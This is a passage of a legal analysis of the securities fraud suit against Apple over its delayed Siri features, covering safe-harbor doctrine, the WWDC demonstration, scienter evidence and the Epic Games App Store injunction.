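In *In re Cutera Securities Litigation* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that adequate warnings protect a forecast regardless of what the speaker believed. If the warnings are inadequate, the plaintiff must still show that the speaker knew the forecast was false. This is a stricter test than for other statements, where deliberate recklessness is enough.

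A company does not have to recite every risk when it makes a spoken forecast. It can say that the remarks include forward-looking statements, caution that actual results could differ materially, and direct listeners to a document with the detailed warnings.

Apple's earnings calls open with a cautionary notice that refers listeners to the risk factors in its SEC filings. In those filings, Apple cautions that the success of new products depends on timely development and that products may have defects. At WWDC, the presenters gave a schedule but no comparable notice in the Siri segment or the closing remarks. Federighi ended the Apple Intelligence presentation by saying that a test version would arrive in the fall, "with some features and additional languages and platforms" following over the next year. China Daily (2024) reported the schedule the next day.

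That schedule helps Apple because it contradicts the claim, on Kessler Topaz's page about the case, that Apple promised these features with the iPhone 16 in the fall of 2024. A listener in June had no basis for expecting all of them by then. But "over the next year" is itself a forecast, and it is a weak warning under the safe harbor because it doesn't mention anything that could delay the features, such as unreliable models or an unsettled design.

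Apple's later wording also made the schedule less clear. On 20 September 2024 it put "Coming this fall" above all the images, although it had told its audience in June that some features would take up to a year. The shorter timeframe gives the National Pension Service a better argument about timing than anything Peterson said on stage.

#### Cook's forecast of January 2025

Cook's promise of the new Siri "over the next several months" was forward-looking because it described a product plan. He made it on an earnings call, where Apple's usual notice about forward-looking statements applied. If Judge Wise finds that the notice and the risk factors were meaningful warnings, the safe harbor protects the forecast even if Cook knew it was wrong.

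Kessler Topaz argues that "generalized risk disclosures" were not enough when existing facts contradicted the forecast. It can cite *In re Alphabet Securities Litigation* (2021), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a company may mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. A warning that a product might be late is of little use to investors if executives have already decided to delay it. Apple can answer that *Alphabet* concerned the truth of the risk disclosures themselves, and that under *Cutera* a speaker's knowledge is irrelevant once the warnings are adequate.

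If the warnings are not enough to protect the forecast, its protection depends on what Cook knew that day. He spoke only five weeks before Apple announced the delay, so this forecast is more vulnerable than those of June 2024 to a claim that the speaker knew it was false, even though it came with better warnings.

#### Assurances that work was on schedule

Cook also assured analysts that Apple was keeping to its schedule. On 1 August 2024, Atif Malik of Citigroup asked whether some features might slip to the following year's software, and Cook said Apple had given a timeframe and was "tracking to that". On 31 October, he said "we're executing well". Both remarks seem to describe how the work was going at the time, which would put them outside the safe harbor.

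The Ninth Circuit has made that argument difficult. In *Wochos v. Tesla* (2021), shareholders sued over Tesla's statements that it was "on track" to produce 5,000 Model 3 cars a week. The court reasoned that announcing any goal implies that present circumstances allow it, so the safe harbor would protect almost nothing if that implication counted as a statement of present fact. A bare assurance of being on track is therefore forward-looking, while a statement of concrete facts about current production would not be. Cook's remarks contain little concrete detail, so *Wochos* probably covers them.

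#### Statements that mix fact and forecast

Other statements combine a claim about existing technology with a prediction. The executives in *In re Quality Systems Securities Litigation* (2017) had described their software company's current sales prospects while predicting growth. The Ninth Circuit held that the safe harbor did not protect the factual claims just because they accompanied a forecast. It added that warnings about the forecast may have to correct a false factual claim to be meaningful.

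In an October 2024 interview with The Wall Street Journal, Federighi said that Apple had "created this foundation that understands personal context and the ability to take action", and that Siri would adopt it in stages over the coming year. The statement about Siri is a forecast, but the judge would have to assess the claim that Apple had created the foundation as a statement of fact. That claim was false if no such foundation existed at the time, and true if it existed but Apple had failed to connect Siri to it reliably.

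#### The plaintiff's answer to the safe harbor

In three paragraphs of the complaint, Kessler Topaz argues that neither the safe harbor nor "bespeaks caution", an older doctrine under which judges protect forecasts that come with suitable warnings, protects the statements. It argues that most, if not all, of them were not forward-looking because they concerned existing facts, mixed fact with intention, or left out existing facts, and that any warnings were inadequate. It also alleges that the defendants knew their forecasts were false, did not believe them, had no reasonable basis for them, or knew of undisclosed facts that seriously undermined them.

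The first of these arguments fits "Available now" and the filmed demonstrations, but not the many sentences in which Apple said that Siri "will" do something. The complaint also applies the argument to all the statements together, although Judge Wise must decide which protection applies to each one.

The final argument sets too low a standard for liability over forecasts. Its wording about undisclosed facts closely follows the Ninth Circuit's 1989 ruling on Apple's Lisa computer and Twiggy disk drive. Six years later, Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act (PSLRA), which requires actual knowledge that a forecast was false or misleading. The Act's safe harbor would still protect an executive who believed a Siri forecast but had no reasonable basis for it.

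### Opinions and sales talk

In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a company that had said it believed its contracts were lawful. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not untrue merely because it proves wrong. An opinion can still create liability if the speaker does not hold it, if it contains a false supporting fact, or if the speaker omits facts about its basis and the omission would mislead a reasonable investor reading the statement fairly and in context. A company that calls its conduct lawful without having consulted a lawyer could be liable for such an omission. *Omnicare* concerned another securities statute, but the Ninth Circuit extended the rule to Rule 10b-5 in *City of Dearborn Heights v. Align Technology* (2017).

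Cook's view that Apple Intelligence was a "compelling reason" to upgrade is an opinion. The National Pension Service would struggle to show that he didn't believe it, since Apple was releasing other AI features at the time. On 31 October, however, he told analysts that the view reflected "both my personal experience and feedback that I'm getting". His opinion therefore included factual claims, which would be false if he had no such experience or feedback. They were probably true if he meant the features Apple had released that week.

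A claim based on omission looks more promising. Analysts regarded the new Siri as a major reason to buy an iPhone 16. An investor might have taken Cook's endorsement to mean that he knew of no serious obstacle to the new Siri. To benefit from that reading, the plaintiff would have to show which obstacles Cook knew of at the time.

The materiality requirement protects sales talk, or "puffery", because the Ninth Circuit assumes that investors do not value a company by feel-good descriptions that nobody can test. "A big leap forward for Siri" and "the start of a new era for Siri", a headline on Apple's website, are almost certainly puffery, since no measurement could prove either phrase false.

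"More personal" is ordinary advertising language on its own, but context can give it a definite meaning. In the Ramsey advertisement, it described a specific ability. Ramsey asked for the name of a man from a meeting a couple of months earlier, and Siri supplied it. By then Apple was also using "more personal" as a label for the unreleased features. Judge Wise could dismiss the phrase as puffery and still treat the scene as a claim about what Siri could do.

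### The filmed demonstration

The airport demonstration may be the most important part of the Siri claim because it doesn't fit a single category. Peterson mostly spoke about the future, asking the audience to "imagine" the trip and saying that it would show how powerful Siri "will be". But as the film ran, she switched to the present tense and said, "What's awesome is that Siri actually cross-references flight details". Afterwards she said that she hadn't had to jump between three apps.

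Apple's best argument is that the whole scene illustrated a planned product. Peterson had just given the one-year schedule, and technology companies often present products before finishing them. On that view, the demonstration was part of a forecast, and the safe harbor could cover it.

On the plaintiff's reading, a viewer could understand that the product was months away and still assume that the film showed real software answering real requests. That viewer would have been misled if, as the National Pension Service alleges, Apple filmed a mock-up of abilities that did not exist. Under *Quality Systems*, the implied claim that the software existed would not be protected just because it accompanied a forecast.

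Kessler Topaz's allegations about this are not entirely consistent. In different places, it writes that Apple had "a barely working prototype", that it had no functional model, and that it had successfully tested only the glowing light around the edge of the screen. A prototype that usually failed could still have completed the airport request once for the camera, in which case the film would be genuine footage, although it might have misled viewers about the software's reliability. If only the light worked, Apple must have simulated the answers. Federighi's account that the film showed working software conflicts with the claim that Apple had no functional model, but not necessarily with the claim that it had a barely working prototype.

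At this stage, Judge Wise can decide only whether it is plausible that the demonstration was misleading, not whose account is true. Of the challenged statements from June 2024, the demonstration seems the most likely to survive the motion on the question of falsity, provided she accepts that a reasonable investor would see it as evidence that the product existed.

#### The demonstration as a deceptive act

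The National Pension Service also relies on the clauses of Rule 10b-5 that forbid fraudulent schemes and practices. It alleges that making and showing the films was itself deceptive, regardless of what Peterson said while they played. It alleges the same about designing and launching the marketing campaign, including the website and the Ramsey advertisement.

This theory could apply to people who did not control the wording. If Apple had the final say over the script, Peterson might not count as the legal "maker" of her own lines under *Janus*, but she could still be liable under *Lorenzo* for knowingly presenting a false demonstration. The theory might also weaken the safe harbor defense, which covers forward-looking statements, because a simulated film is arguably an act that creates a false appearance. Apple can reply that a film accompanying a forecast is part of the same message, and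 that a plaintiff shouldn't escape the safe harbor by relabeling a statement as an act.

The Ninth Circuit once required a scheme to involve more than misleading statements. In *Alphabet*, it recognized that after *Lorenzo* scheme and misstatement claims can overlap, so using the same keynote for both does not by itself defeat the scheme claim. The plaintiff still has to show intent and reliance. In *Stoneridge Investment Partners v. Scientific-Atlanta* (2008), the Supreme Court rejected a claim based on deceptive transactions that investors had never known about. Investors could see the finished Siri films but not their design or approval, so the scheme claim is strongest when it is based on showing the films rather than preparing them.

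Kessler Topaz writes that "Apple created, designed, prepared, and approved" the films, but does not identify who did each task or what that person knew. This may be enough to describe Apple's conduct, but it does little to establish Federighi's or Peterson's part in it. The same passage includes Peterson's demonstration of Siri explaining how to schedule a message. Apple released that feature in the first group, in October 2024, so the demonstration is weak evidence of a scheme to show features that did not exist.

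### What the advertising watchdog found

The National Advertising Division (NAD), the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, reviews advertisements for accuracy and recommends changes. It cannot fine a company, but it can refer one that ignores its recommendations to the Federal Trade Commission. Its review of Apple Intelligence is one of a wider run of cases about "AI-washing", or exaggerating what an AI product can do, according to Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026).

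The NAD announced its decision on 22 April 2025 in BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims* (2025). It found that placing "Available Now" above descriptions of many features reasonably conveyed that all of them were available when the iPhone 16 went on sale, but Apple released features in stages between October 2024 and March 2025. The NAD also found that Apple's footnotes and small print did not correct this impression because they were not clear enough or close enough to the claim.

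Apple disagreed with the findings about features that had since become available, but agreed to follow the recommendations. It had already removed the heading in late March, according to Thurrott's *Apple Removes ‘Available Now’ Label From its Apple Intelligence Page*. Its revised page described the Siri abilities as "in development".

The sources conflict on what the NAD decided about Siri. According to the announcement, Apple changed its Siri claims and permanently withdrew the "More Personal Siri" film, so the NAD "did not review these claims". But the complaint quotes the full decision as finding that the description of Siri below "Available now" conveyed that the new abilities came with the iPhone 16, "which it was not". Most likely, the NAD assessed the website's wording but not the truth of the Ramsey advertisement. Kessler Topaz accepts that the NAD did not review the advertisement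 on its merits. Judge Wise can probably consult the full decision.

Kessler Topaz draws a further conclusion that the review does not support. Apple gave the NAD product demonstrations and support pages for several features but nothing comparable for the new Siri, which the complaint calls a "tacit admission" that Apple could not show even basic functionality. By then Apple had told the NAD that the features were late and was withdrawing the claims, so it had little reason to defend them. The lack of such material in early 2025 is therefore weak evidence of what existed in June 2024. The NAD considered whether customers could use the features and made no finding about the prototype.

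The NAD's review also applied a different test from the one in this lawsuit. An advertiser must have a reasonable basis for its claims before publishing them, and the NAD judges an ad by the overall impression it gives consumers. Unlike the court, the NAD does not have to find intent to deceive or consider what matters to investors.

In *In re Carter-Wallace Securities Litigation* (1998), the federal appeals court in New York held that drug advertisements in medical journals could support a shareholder claim, because market professionals might use them to value the company. Apple's website and television campaign reached a far wider audience, and analysts were watching for signs that AI would sell phones. The ruling does not bind Judge Wise, but it weakens the objection that Apple aimed its advertisements at customers rather than investors.

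Consumers and investors nevertheless had different information. A shopper might see "Available now" and read no further. Analysts had heard Cook discuss the schedule on two earnings calls, and the complaint's own quotations suggest that they understood it. After the August call, the research firm Evercore ISI expected a "staggered launch" of the AI features. Citigroup later wrote that the market had expected the major Siri update in April or May 2025. The quotations also show that analysts believed the features were coming and counted on them to sell iPhones, so news that the software barely worked could well have mattered to them.

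## Whether Apple's executives knew

A false statement about Siri is fraud only if the speaker meant to deceive investors or was deliberately reckless about the truth. Stempel reports that Apple's main argument on this point is that there is no proof it knew in June 2024 that two advanced Siri features would take longer than expected.

That argument covers only part of what the National Pension Service alleges. It alleges that executives said the features would arrive within a year when they knew this was false, but it also challenges how Apple presented the software. Kessler Topaz writes that Apple barely had a working prototype and announced the features with mock-up videos of technology that did not exist. An executive could know that a video was staged and still sincerely expect engineers to finish the product within a year. He would not be liable for the schedule, because a forecast is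 fraudulent only if the speaker actually knew it was false, but he could be liable for the video.

### What makes an inference strong

*Tellabs*, the Supreme Court case on the "strong inference" of scienter that the PSLRA requires, also involved a product that allegedly was not ready. According to the opinion, shareholders accused a network equipment maker's chief executive of indicating that a new device was available for delivery when it was not. Their complaint drew on 27 confidential sources.

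Under the Court's test, it is enough for the plaintiff at this stage if the guilty and innocent explanations are equally plausible. Justice Scalia objected that an inference is not "strong" when the opposing one is just as likely. If a statue vanished from a room that only two people could have entered, he reasoned, nobody would say there was a strong inference that either one took it. He doubted that exact ties were common enough for the difference to matter much.

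Vague allegations count against the plaintiff, but the judge must consider their combined weight before rejecting them. A financial motive can help the plaintiff a great deal, although a plaintiff can succeed without one. The justices sent the Tellabs case back to the lower appeals court to apply the test, and that court let the case proceed in 2008.

Deliberate recklessness is also a demanding standard. In the Ninth Circuit, it means that the speaker knew of the danger of misleading investors, or that the danger was so obvious that he must have known. Carelessness, such as an executive's failure to ask enough questions before going on stage, is not enough.

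### When former employees count

Without discovery, shareholders' lawyers often rely on anonymous former employees. Under the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Zucco Partners v. Digimarc Corp.* (2009), a complaint that uses such witnesses to show scienter must describe them in enough detail to show that they are reliable and have personal knowledge. Their accounts must themselves also point to intent or deliberate recklessness.

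In that case, six former Digimarc employees described improper accounting at the company. Two of them had left before the period in question. Several others repeated what colleagues had told them and gave few details about which projects or entries were involved. The court found these statements too vague to trust, though it did not automatically exclude hearsay. Much of the remaining evidence showed only that employees had disagreed with management about the accounting.

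The shareholders in the Ninth Circuit's *E. Ohman J:or Fonder AB v. NVIDIA Corp* (2023) had better witnesses than those suing Apple. They alleged that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had concealed how much of the company's revenue came from cryptocurrency miners. One former employee had met Huang every month and heard him discuss the miners' purchases at quarterly reviews. The court let the claim against Huang proceed but not the one against the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, because the complaint showed only that she could have looked at the sales data. NVIDIA took the case to the Supreme Court, which dismissed the appeal in December 2024 without deciding it.

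A witness's seniority does not make up for a lack of knowledge. In April 2024, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a securities fraud suit against J2 Global. The complaint relied heavily on former employees, according to Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit rejects securities claims, viewing confidential witness allegations with skepticism*. They included a regional managing director and the global head of human resources, but the court rejected most of their allegations, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Securities Fraud Claims* (2024).

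### The evidence about Siri

Kessler Topaz's own witness on Siri's progress is FE-1, the former senior engineer. Most of the other evidence about the software comes from March and April 2025 articles in Bloomberg, The Information and The New York Times. Judges can consider press reports, but publication does not make an anonymous quotation more reliable. In *In re McKesson HBOC Securities Litigation* (2000), a judge in the same federal district held that an article, like any other allegation, counts only if it is detailed enough to seem reliable.

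| Allegation | Source | Period described | Defendant reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri staff had never seen working versions of the features shown at WWDC | Former employee, in The Information | June 2024 | None by name |
| Apple had only a "barely working" prototype | Bloomberg's own reporting | June 2024 | None by name |
| The WWDC version was a demonstration with no product behind it | FE-1, who learned this in September 2024 | June 2024 | None by name |
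| Apple's leaders tried the software and found it unfit for release | FE-1 | Around December 2024 or January 2025 | Federighi; "likely" Cook |
| Executives raised strong concerns after their own tests | Unnamed people, in Bloomberg | Before the delay of 7 March 2025 | Federighi |
| Siri was wrong on nearly a third of requests | Three unnamed people, in The New York Times | No date given | None by name |
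| The features worked properly two-thirds to 80% of the time | Siri director Robby Walker, through unnamed people in Bloomberg | Probably early 2025 | None by name |
| Bonuses and share awards depended on sales, profit and the share price | Apple's SEC filings | Fiscal 2024 | Cook and Maestri |

#### What existed in June 2024

The account in The Information is most relevant to the WWDC presentation. According to the complaint, the former employee recalled that members of the Siri team were surprised by the demonstrations. If the people responsible for Siri had never seen the features work, Apple may well have simulated them. But the team's reaction is known only through a reporter's account of what the unnamed former employee said, and a small group elsewhere in Apple could have built a prototype without showing it to the whole team.

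The origin of Bloomberg's phrase "barely working prototype" is less certain than the complaint might suggest. Kessler Topaz cites it alongside remarks Walker made at a staff meeting, but the original passage, quoted in *Leaked Apple Siri Meeting* (Tsai, 2025), shows that Bloomberg attributed the claim to its own reporting, not to Walker.

FE-1 joined the AI work three months after the presentation. The engineer then learned that "Apple AI" was only a proof of concept and that the WWDC films showed what it might look like if its language model existed. Kessler Topaz does not identify who told FE-1 this. As evidence about June 2024, the engineer's account has much the same weakness as the accounts of the *Zucco* witnesses who repeated what others had told them.

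"Apple AI" is also unclear. Apple released Writing Tools, which depend on a language model, in October 2024, so FE-1 cannot have meant that Apple had no working model for any feature. The engineer probably meant the model for the new Siri. Kessler Topaz could easily clarify this in a revised complaint, but for now the ambiguity counts against the plaintiff.

FE-1's first-hand experience may be more useful than what FE-1 heard about WWDC. The team could not test the model on phones until about December, which is hard to reconcile with a film of working software on an iPhone six months earlier. Apple might say that it filmed an earlier version, or one that ran on special equipment. Without such an explanation, FE-1's account as someone who worked on the product gives some support to the allegation of a mock-up.

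None of this evidence shows that a particular executive knew the prototype's condition in June 2024, so Kessler Topaz has to infer that knowledge from the executives' roles. The inference is most natural for Peterson, because a presenter would normally know whether the assistant was really answering her. Federighi ran software engineering and introduced the features, so he had good reason to know too, while Cook was further from the work. But the scienter allegations do not describe the filming, any test Peterson or Federighi attended, or anything an engineer told them.

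The schedule is harder still to attack. The scienter allegations include no internal timetable from June 2024 that was longer than the public one, and no warning to an executive that a year would be too short. FE-1 said that engineers knew the product was nowhere near ready when Apple announced it, but Apple had not claimed it was ready for release and had said the work would take up to a year. The engineers' argument over how many models to use shows that Apple had left a major decision unresolved, which made the schedule risky, but it does not show that executives knew the schedule was false.

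#### What executives learned that winter

The evidence that executives knew is stronger for the period after the software reached their phones. FE-1 said that staff worked late, on weekends and through holidays to prepare it for "internal carry", Apple's term for testing on employees' devices, but that by December 2024 it still had only a 50% chance of working at that stage. Apple then gave test phones to its leaders, "definitely Federighi, but also likely Cook". Word came back that Apple could not release the software in its current state.

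In response, FE-1's team focused on the features Apple had promoted at WWDC. The engineer also recalled that Federighi was on the call when employees learned of the decision to delay the release.

Bloomberg separately reported on 7 March 2025, the day Apple announced the delay, that Federighi and other executives had "voiced strong concerns internally" because the features did not work properly, or as advertised, in their own tests. Kessler Topaz quotes this twice before the scienter chapter, but only the second quotation includes Bloomberg's statement that it happened "in the lead-up to the latest delay". The concerns therefore probably date from early 2025, or late 2024 at the earliest, which makes them weak evidence of what Federighi believed at WWDC.

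The plaintiff's best evidence of Federighi's knowledge is FE-1's description of tests that took place after his last challenged statement, in The Wall Street Journal interview of 22 October 2024. Kessler Topaz might reply that the alleged scheme continued, since Apple ran the Ramsey advertisement until March. The firm would then need facts showing that Federighi had some control over the campaign after he tried the software.

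On 30 January 2025, probably after the tests had begun, Cook promised analysts the new Siri. If he had already used the software and agreed that Apple could not release it on schedule, he knew the promise was false.

FE-1's account does not quite establish this. The engineer first said that Cook "likely" took part in the tests, but later spoke as if Cook certainly had. FE-1 does not claim to have met Cook, received his feedback or seen a report addressed to him. Under the *NVIDIA* decision, it is not enough that an executive might have had access to damaging information. FE-1 did say that Walker and John Giannandrea, Apple's head of AI, received weekly progress reports from September to February, but neither is a defendant. It would be natural for Giannandrea to pass bad news to Cook, but Kessler Topaz does not identify a meeting or message in which he did.

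The date Apple decided on the delay matters just as much. FE-1 believes leaders made the decision around the time they first used the software, which could place it before Cook's January promise. But Bloomberg reported that engineers had been "racing to fix a rash of bugs" since mid-February, which suggests Apple was still trying to release the features two weeks after Cook spoke. Software that was unfit for release in December might also have seemed fixable by April or May, when analysts expected the features.

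Kessler Topaz argues that the inference is stronger because Apple announced the delay only 36 days after the promise. Managers' view of a product can worsen suddenly, especially during testing, but an executive who promises a release within months should normally have some idea of the product's current condition. The short interval makes it more likely that Cook knew of serious trouble, but does not establish whether he thought Apple could overcome it.

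#### The failure rates and the staff meeting

The New York Times reported on 12 April 2025 that internal tests had found Siri's answers inaccurate on nearly a third of requests. This roughly matches Walker's figure of a two-thirds to 80% success rate. The two reports may support each other or may describe the same tests. Neither report dates those results to June 2024 or identifies a defendant who received them.

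The figures are also hard to reconcile with the allegation that Apple had no functional model. An assistant that succeeds on two requests in three is functional in an everyday sense, although few people would trust it to send messages for them. If the results come from early 2025, engineers may have made real progress since WWDC. The results do not show how much of the assistant worked at the time of WWDC.

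Bloomberg Law's *Apple’s Siri Chief Calls AI Delays ‘Ugly’ and Promises Fixes* (2025) attributes its account of Walker's remarks at the all-hands meeting to people who knew about the meeting and asked not to be named because it was private. Walker said that promoting the technology before it was ready had made matters worse. According to the complaint, he also said that Federighi and Giannandrea felt "intense personal accountability".

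Kessler Topaz treats these remarks as evidence that the problems were well known inside Apple. The problems were well known by March 2025, but by then Apple had already told the public about the delay. Senior managers can also feel accountable for a failure they did not foresee. Walker's statement that staff testing the features had probably wondered "Are these ready?" is more useful evidence, because it implies that doubts were widespread before the announcement. He did not say when those doubts began or whether Cook shared them.

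Other parts of the speech help Apple. Willison (2025), in the blog entry *14th March 2025*, quotes Bloomberg's report that Apple had postponed the features over quality and wanted to release them only when they were polished. Walker thought the team could raise the success rate. He compared the project to an attempt to swim to Hawaii in which the team had covered hundreds of miles and set a record without arriving. These remarks fit the innocent explanation that the team tried to build the product and fell short, but they do not exclude fraud by the people who had chosen the features and the release date.

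### The importance of the iPhone

Kessler Topaz also argues that Siri mattered too much for the executives not to know its condition. The iPhone brought in $201.2 billion in fiscal 2024, slightly over half of Apple's sales. An analyst at Needham estimated that 89% to 96% of revenue depended on the iPhone directly or indirectly. Apple was under pressure because iPhone sales in the quarter before WWDC had fallen by more than 10% from a year earlier, while rivals were announcing AI products.

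This is a "core operations" argument. In *Zucco*, the Ninth Circuit said that a fact's importance to the business does not normally prove that managers knew it. The argument can succeed if the complaint gives specific details of the executives' access to the information, or in the rare case where it would be "absurd" to suggest that they did not know. As an example of such a rare case, the court cited *Berson v. Applied Signal Technology* (2008), in which customers had ordered a contractor to stop work worth tens of millions of dollars and the contractor had reassigned 50 to 75 employees.

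The iPhone is clearly important to Apple, but the question is whether executives knew the condition of a few unreleased features. In June 2024, that was a technical matter, and a chief executive might have learned about it only through summaries. By January 2025, the features were on executives' test phones and the iPhone 16 campaign was built partly around them, so it would have been much harder to believe that executives didn't know. For the later period, the argument that executives would have known about such an important product could add weight to FE-1's testimony.

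Kessler Topaz also argues that executives who spoke often about Siri and answered detailed questions about its release must have either known the facts or recklessly failed to check them. Huang's public claims to know his market's "every single move" helped the plaintiffs against him, but Cook's answers were less specific. If FE-1's dates are right, the "personal experience" Cook cited in October 2024 cannot have included the new Siri on a phone.

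A 2014 Ninth Circuit decision about NVIDIA shows the limits of these arguments. Investors alleged that the company had concealed defects in two products. Judge O'Connell, writing for the court, found no strong inference of scienter from the allegations individually, from the allegations together, or from the products' importance to the business. Apple can argue that its executives, too, may have known about technical problems without knowing how serious they would become.

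### Money and departures

Kessler Topaz alleges a financial motive for Cook and Maestri but none for Federighi or Peterson. Under Apple's cash incentive plan, Cook and Maestri would receive the maximum payment if annual sales reached $390 billion and operating income reached $118.7 billion. Apple reported sales of $391 billion and operating income of $123.2 billion for fiscal 2024. Cook received $12 million and Maestri received $4 million.

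The iPhone 16 could have contributed only a little to those results, because it went on sale on 20 September 2024, nine days before the end of Apple's fiscal year on 28 September. But Apple's sales exceeded the top target by only about $1 billion, so Apple might have missed it without a successful launch. Kessler Topaz does not estimate how many early buyers wanted the new Siri, or how much smaller the bonuses would have been if Apple had narrowly missed the target.

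The share awards were worth more. Cook received 477,301 shares and Maestri 127,282 because Apple's three-year shareholder return had beaten that of about 81% of S&P 500 companies. A rise in the share price after WWDC could have improved that ranking. But for fiscal 2024 alone, the year the share price was allegedly inflated, Apple ranked at about the 71st percentile, so much of its advantage seems to have come from earlier years.

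In early October 2024, two weeks after the iPhone 16 launch, Cook sold $50.3 million of the newly received shares and Maestri sold $13.4 million. Apple withheld the rest of each award for tax. Both men sold under plans that set the terms of their trades in advance, which makes the timing of the sales less suspicious. Maestri had adopted his plan in November 2023, seven months before WWDC. Only the date of Cook's plan could trouble a judge. He adopted it on 24 May 2024, 17 days before WWDC, when he presumably knew about the coming announcement.

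The Ninth Circuit treats share sales as suspicious only when they are dramatically out of line with a person's earlier trading. In alleging motive, the shareholders do not compare these sales with previous years or with the shares each man kept. Most chief executives also have bonuses tied to company sales and the share price, so this kind of motive is weak evidence of dishonesty.

Maestri's motive is even less relevant to the Siri claims, because Kessler Topaz attributes the allegedly false statements about Siri to Cook, Federighi and Peterson, not to him. His pay may matter more to the injunction claim.

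The complaint also cites Giannandrea's removal from Siri in March 2025 and his retirement, which Apple announced that December. *Zucco* requires a plaintiff to distinguish a suspicious departure from an ordinary one. Cook's reported loss of confidence in Giannandrea would explain his removal without any fraud. Fortune reports that Apple also moved some of Giannandrea's staff to Federighi, which would be odd if Apple believed Federighi had caused the problem by deceiving people.

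### Apple's denial that it faked the demonstration

Apple's executives publicly rejected the accusation in June 2025. Federighi told The Wall Street Journal's Joanna Stern that the WWDC film showed real software that used a large language model and searched the user's data by meaning. Greg Joswiak, Apple's head of marketing, denied that the software was "demoware", or software built only for show. He said Apple had expected to release it later in 2024.

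These denials are specific, and Federighi was in a position to know. But they came three months after an embarrassing delay, when both men had an obvious interest in defending Apple.

*Tellabs* requires Judge Wise to weigh plausible innocent explanations, so she may consider the one Federighi gave, but she cannot treat his version of the facts as evidence against the complaint. If the case reaches discovery, the raw footage and the software used for the film could show whether his account is accurate.

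### Two explanations for the same events

| Period | Culpable explanation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Apple needed an answer to its rivals, so it filmed features that barely existed and announced a date it knew it would miss. | Apple had an early version that worked well enough to film and expected to make it reliable within a year. |
| September and October 2024 | Apple used the missing features to sell the iPhone 16 while engineers still had only a proof of concept. | Apple released other features on schedule and thought the new Siri would follow. |
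| December 2024 and January 2025 | Executives tried the software, saw that it had failed and promised it to investors anyway. | Executives found serious faults but believed that engineers could fix them by spring. |
| March 2025 | Apple admitted the delay when it could no longer hide it. | Apple admitted the delay when it concluded that more repairs would not be enough. |

On the facts alleged, Apple's executives seem more likely to have believed the schedule they announced in June 2024 than to have lied about it. Software projects often run late because engineers underestimate how much work it takes to turn a good demonstration into a reliable product. Apple also had a reason not to lie about the date, because customers and reporters would notice within a year. The risk of embarrassment does not deter every fraud, but a false date would have helped Apple only briefly.

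The film is a closer question because someone who presents a simulation as working software knows about the deception immediately, whether or not the software later ships on schedule. The evidence that Apple did this is thin and mostly second-hand, but a judge who accepts it as true might reasonably infer that Peterson and Federighi knew. Inferring that Cook knew would require a further step.

The evidence of what executives knew is strongest for the January forecast, but that forecast also has the strongest legal protection, because adequate warnings would shield it whatever Cook knew. The June film came with much weaker warnings and could be a false statement about the present, but the evidence of what executives knew at the time is also much weaker. The National Pension Service does not have a statement with both strong evidence of knowledge and weak legal protection.

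Apple plainly knew that customers could not use the new Siri on 28 October 2024, when its web page used the words "Available now". The plaintiff therefore does not need evidence about the prototype to show that someone at Apple knew the literal truth, but it must still connect that knowledge to an intent to mislead. Apple's press release that day correctly described the features as still to come, so carelessness is a plausible explanation for the wording on the web page.

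Kessler Topaz would normally also have to identify a responsible person at Apple with the necessary state of mind. In *Glazer Capital Management v. Magistri* (2008), the Ninth Circuit left open an exception for company statements so dramatically false that some senior official must have known. The standard example, from the *Tellabs* case after it returned to the lower court, is a carmaker that announces a million sales of a vehicle when it has sold none. Apple's heading was wrong about Siri but right about several other features on the same page, so it probably isn't false enough to qualify for the exception.

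If Judge Wise finds the evidence insufficient but allows an amended complaint, Kessler Topaz will need witnesses closer to the decisions. An engineer who worked on the WWDC film could say whether Siri really answered Peterson. The most useful witness on the January forecast would be someone who discussed the test results with Cook before he spoke to analysts.

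## The App Store claim and why it has paused the case

The National Pension Service has much better evidence for its App Store claim. In its quarterly filings, Apple told investors that it had "implemented a plan to comply" with the Epic Games injunction. A federal judge later found, based on Apple's internal documents and its managers' sworn testimony, that Apple had designed the plan to defeat the injunction. But Judge Wise has paused the shareholder case because the Supreme Court is now reviewing that ruling.

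### What the injunction required

Epic Games, which makes the video game *Fortnite*, sued Apple in 2020 over its App Store rules. Developers who sold digital goods inside an iPhone app, such as a costume for a game character, had to use Apple's payment system, and Apple usually kept 30% of the price. Apple also barred developers from using the app to direct customers to other ways of paying, a restriction lawyers call an "anti-steering" rule.

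Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers tried the case without a jury in May 2021. She rejected Epic's federal antitrust claims and let Apple keep requiring its own payment system inside apps. But she found that the anti-steering rule violated California's Unfair Competition Law because it kept customers from learning about lower prices elsewhere. On 10 September 2021, she ordered Apple to stop prohibiting developers from including "buttons, external links, or other calls to action" that lead to other payment methods.

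According to Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), its request for Supreme Court review, that order is 75 words long. The order does not address fees. Apple had never charged for purchases outside apps, and it did not yet allow links to them.

The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction during Apple's appeal and upheld it in April 2023. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 16 January 2024, and the injunction took effect the next day.

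### Apple's plan of January 2024

Apple put its plan into effect on the day of the Supreme Court's decision. It dropped the ban on links but set conditions for developers who wanted to use them:

- Apple would take 27% of the price of digital goods that a customer bought on the developer's website within seven days of following the link. Some developers would pay less, down to 12%.
- The link could appear only once in the app, and not on a page where customers could buy through Apple's system.
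- Developers had to choose from five templates for the wording.
- A "button" could not have a visible shape. Its background had to match the page around it.
- Customers who tapped the link would see a warning that Apple was not responsible for the privacy or security of purchases on the web.
- The link could not carry information that would log customers in automatically or take them to a particular product.
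- Members of two Apple programs for video and news apps, which offered reduced fees, could not use links at all.

### Why a 27% fee could cost more than a 30% fee

Apple's 30% fee covered payment processing. A developer who used a link had to pay Apple 27% and pay an outside company to process the purchase. The developer saved money only if outside processing cost less than 3% of the price.

Suppose a customer spends $10 and outside processing costs 5%, a figure chosen for illustration:

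| | Apple's system | Link with a 27% fee | Link with no fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's fee | $3.00 | $2.70 | $0 |
| Outside processing | $0 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Developer keeps | $7.00 | $6.80 | $9.50 |
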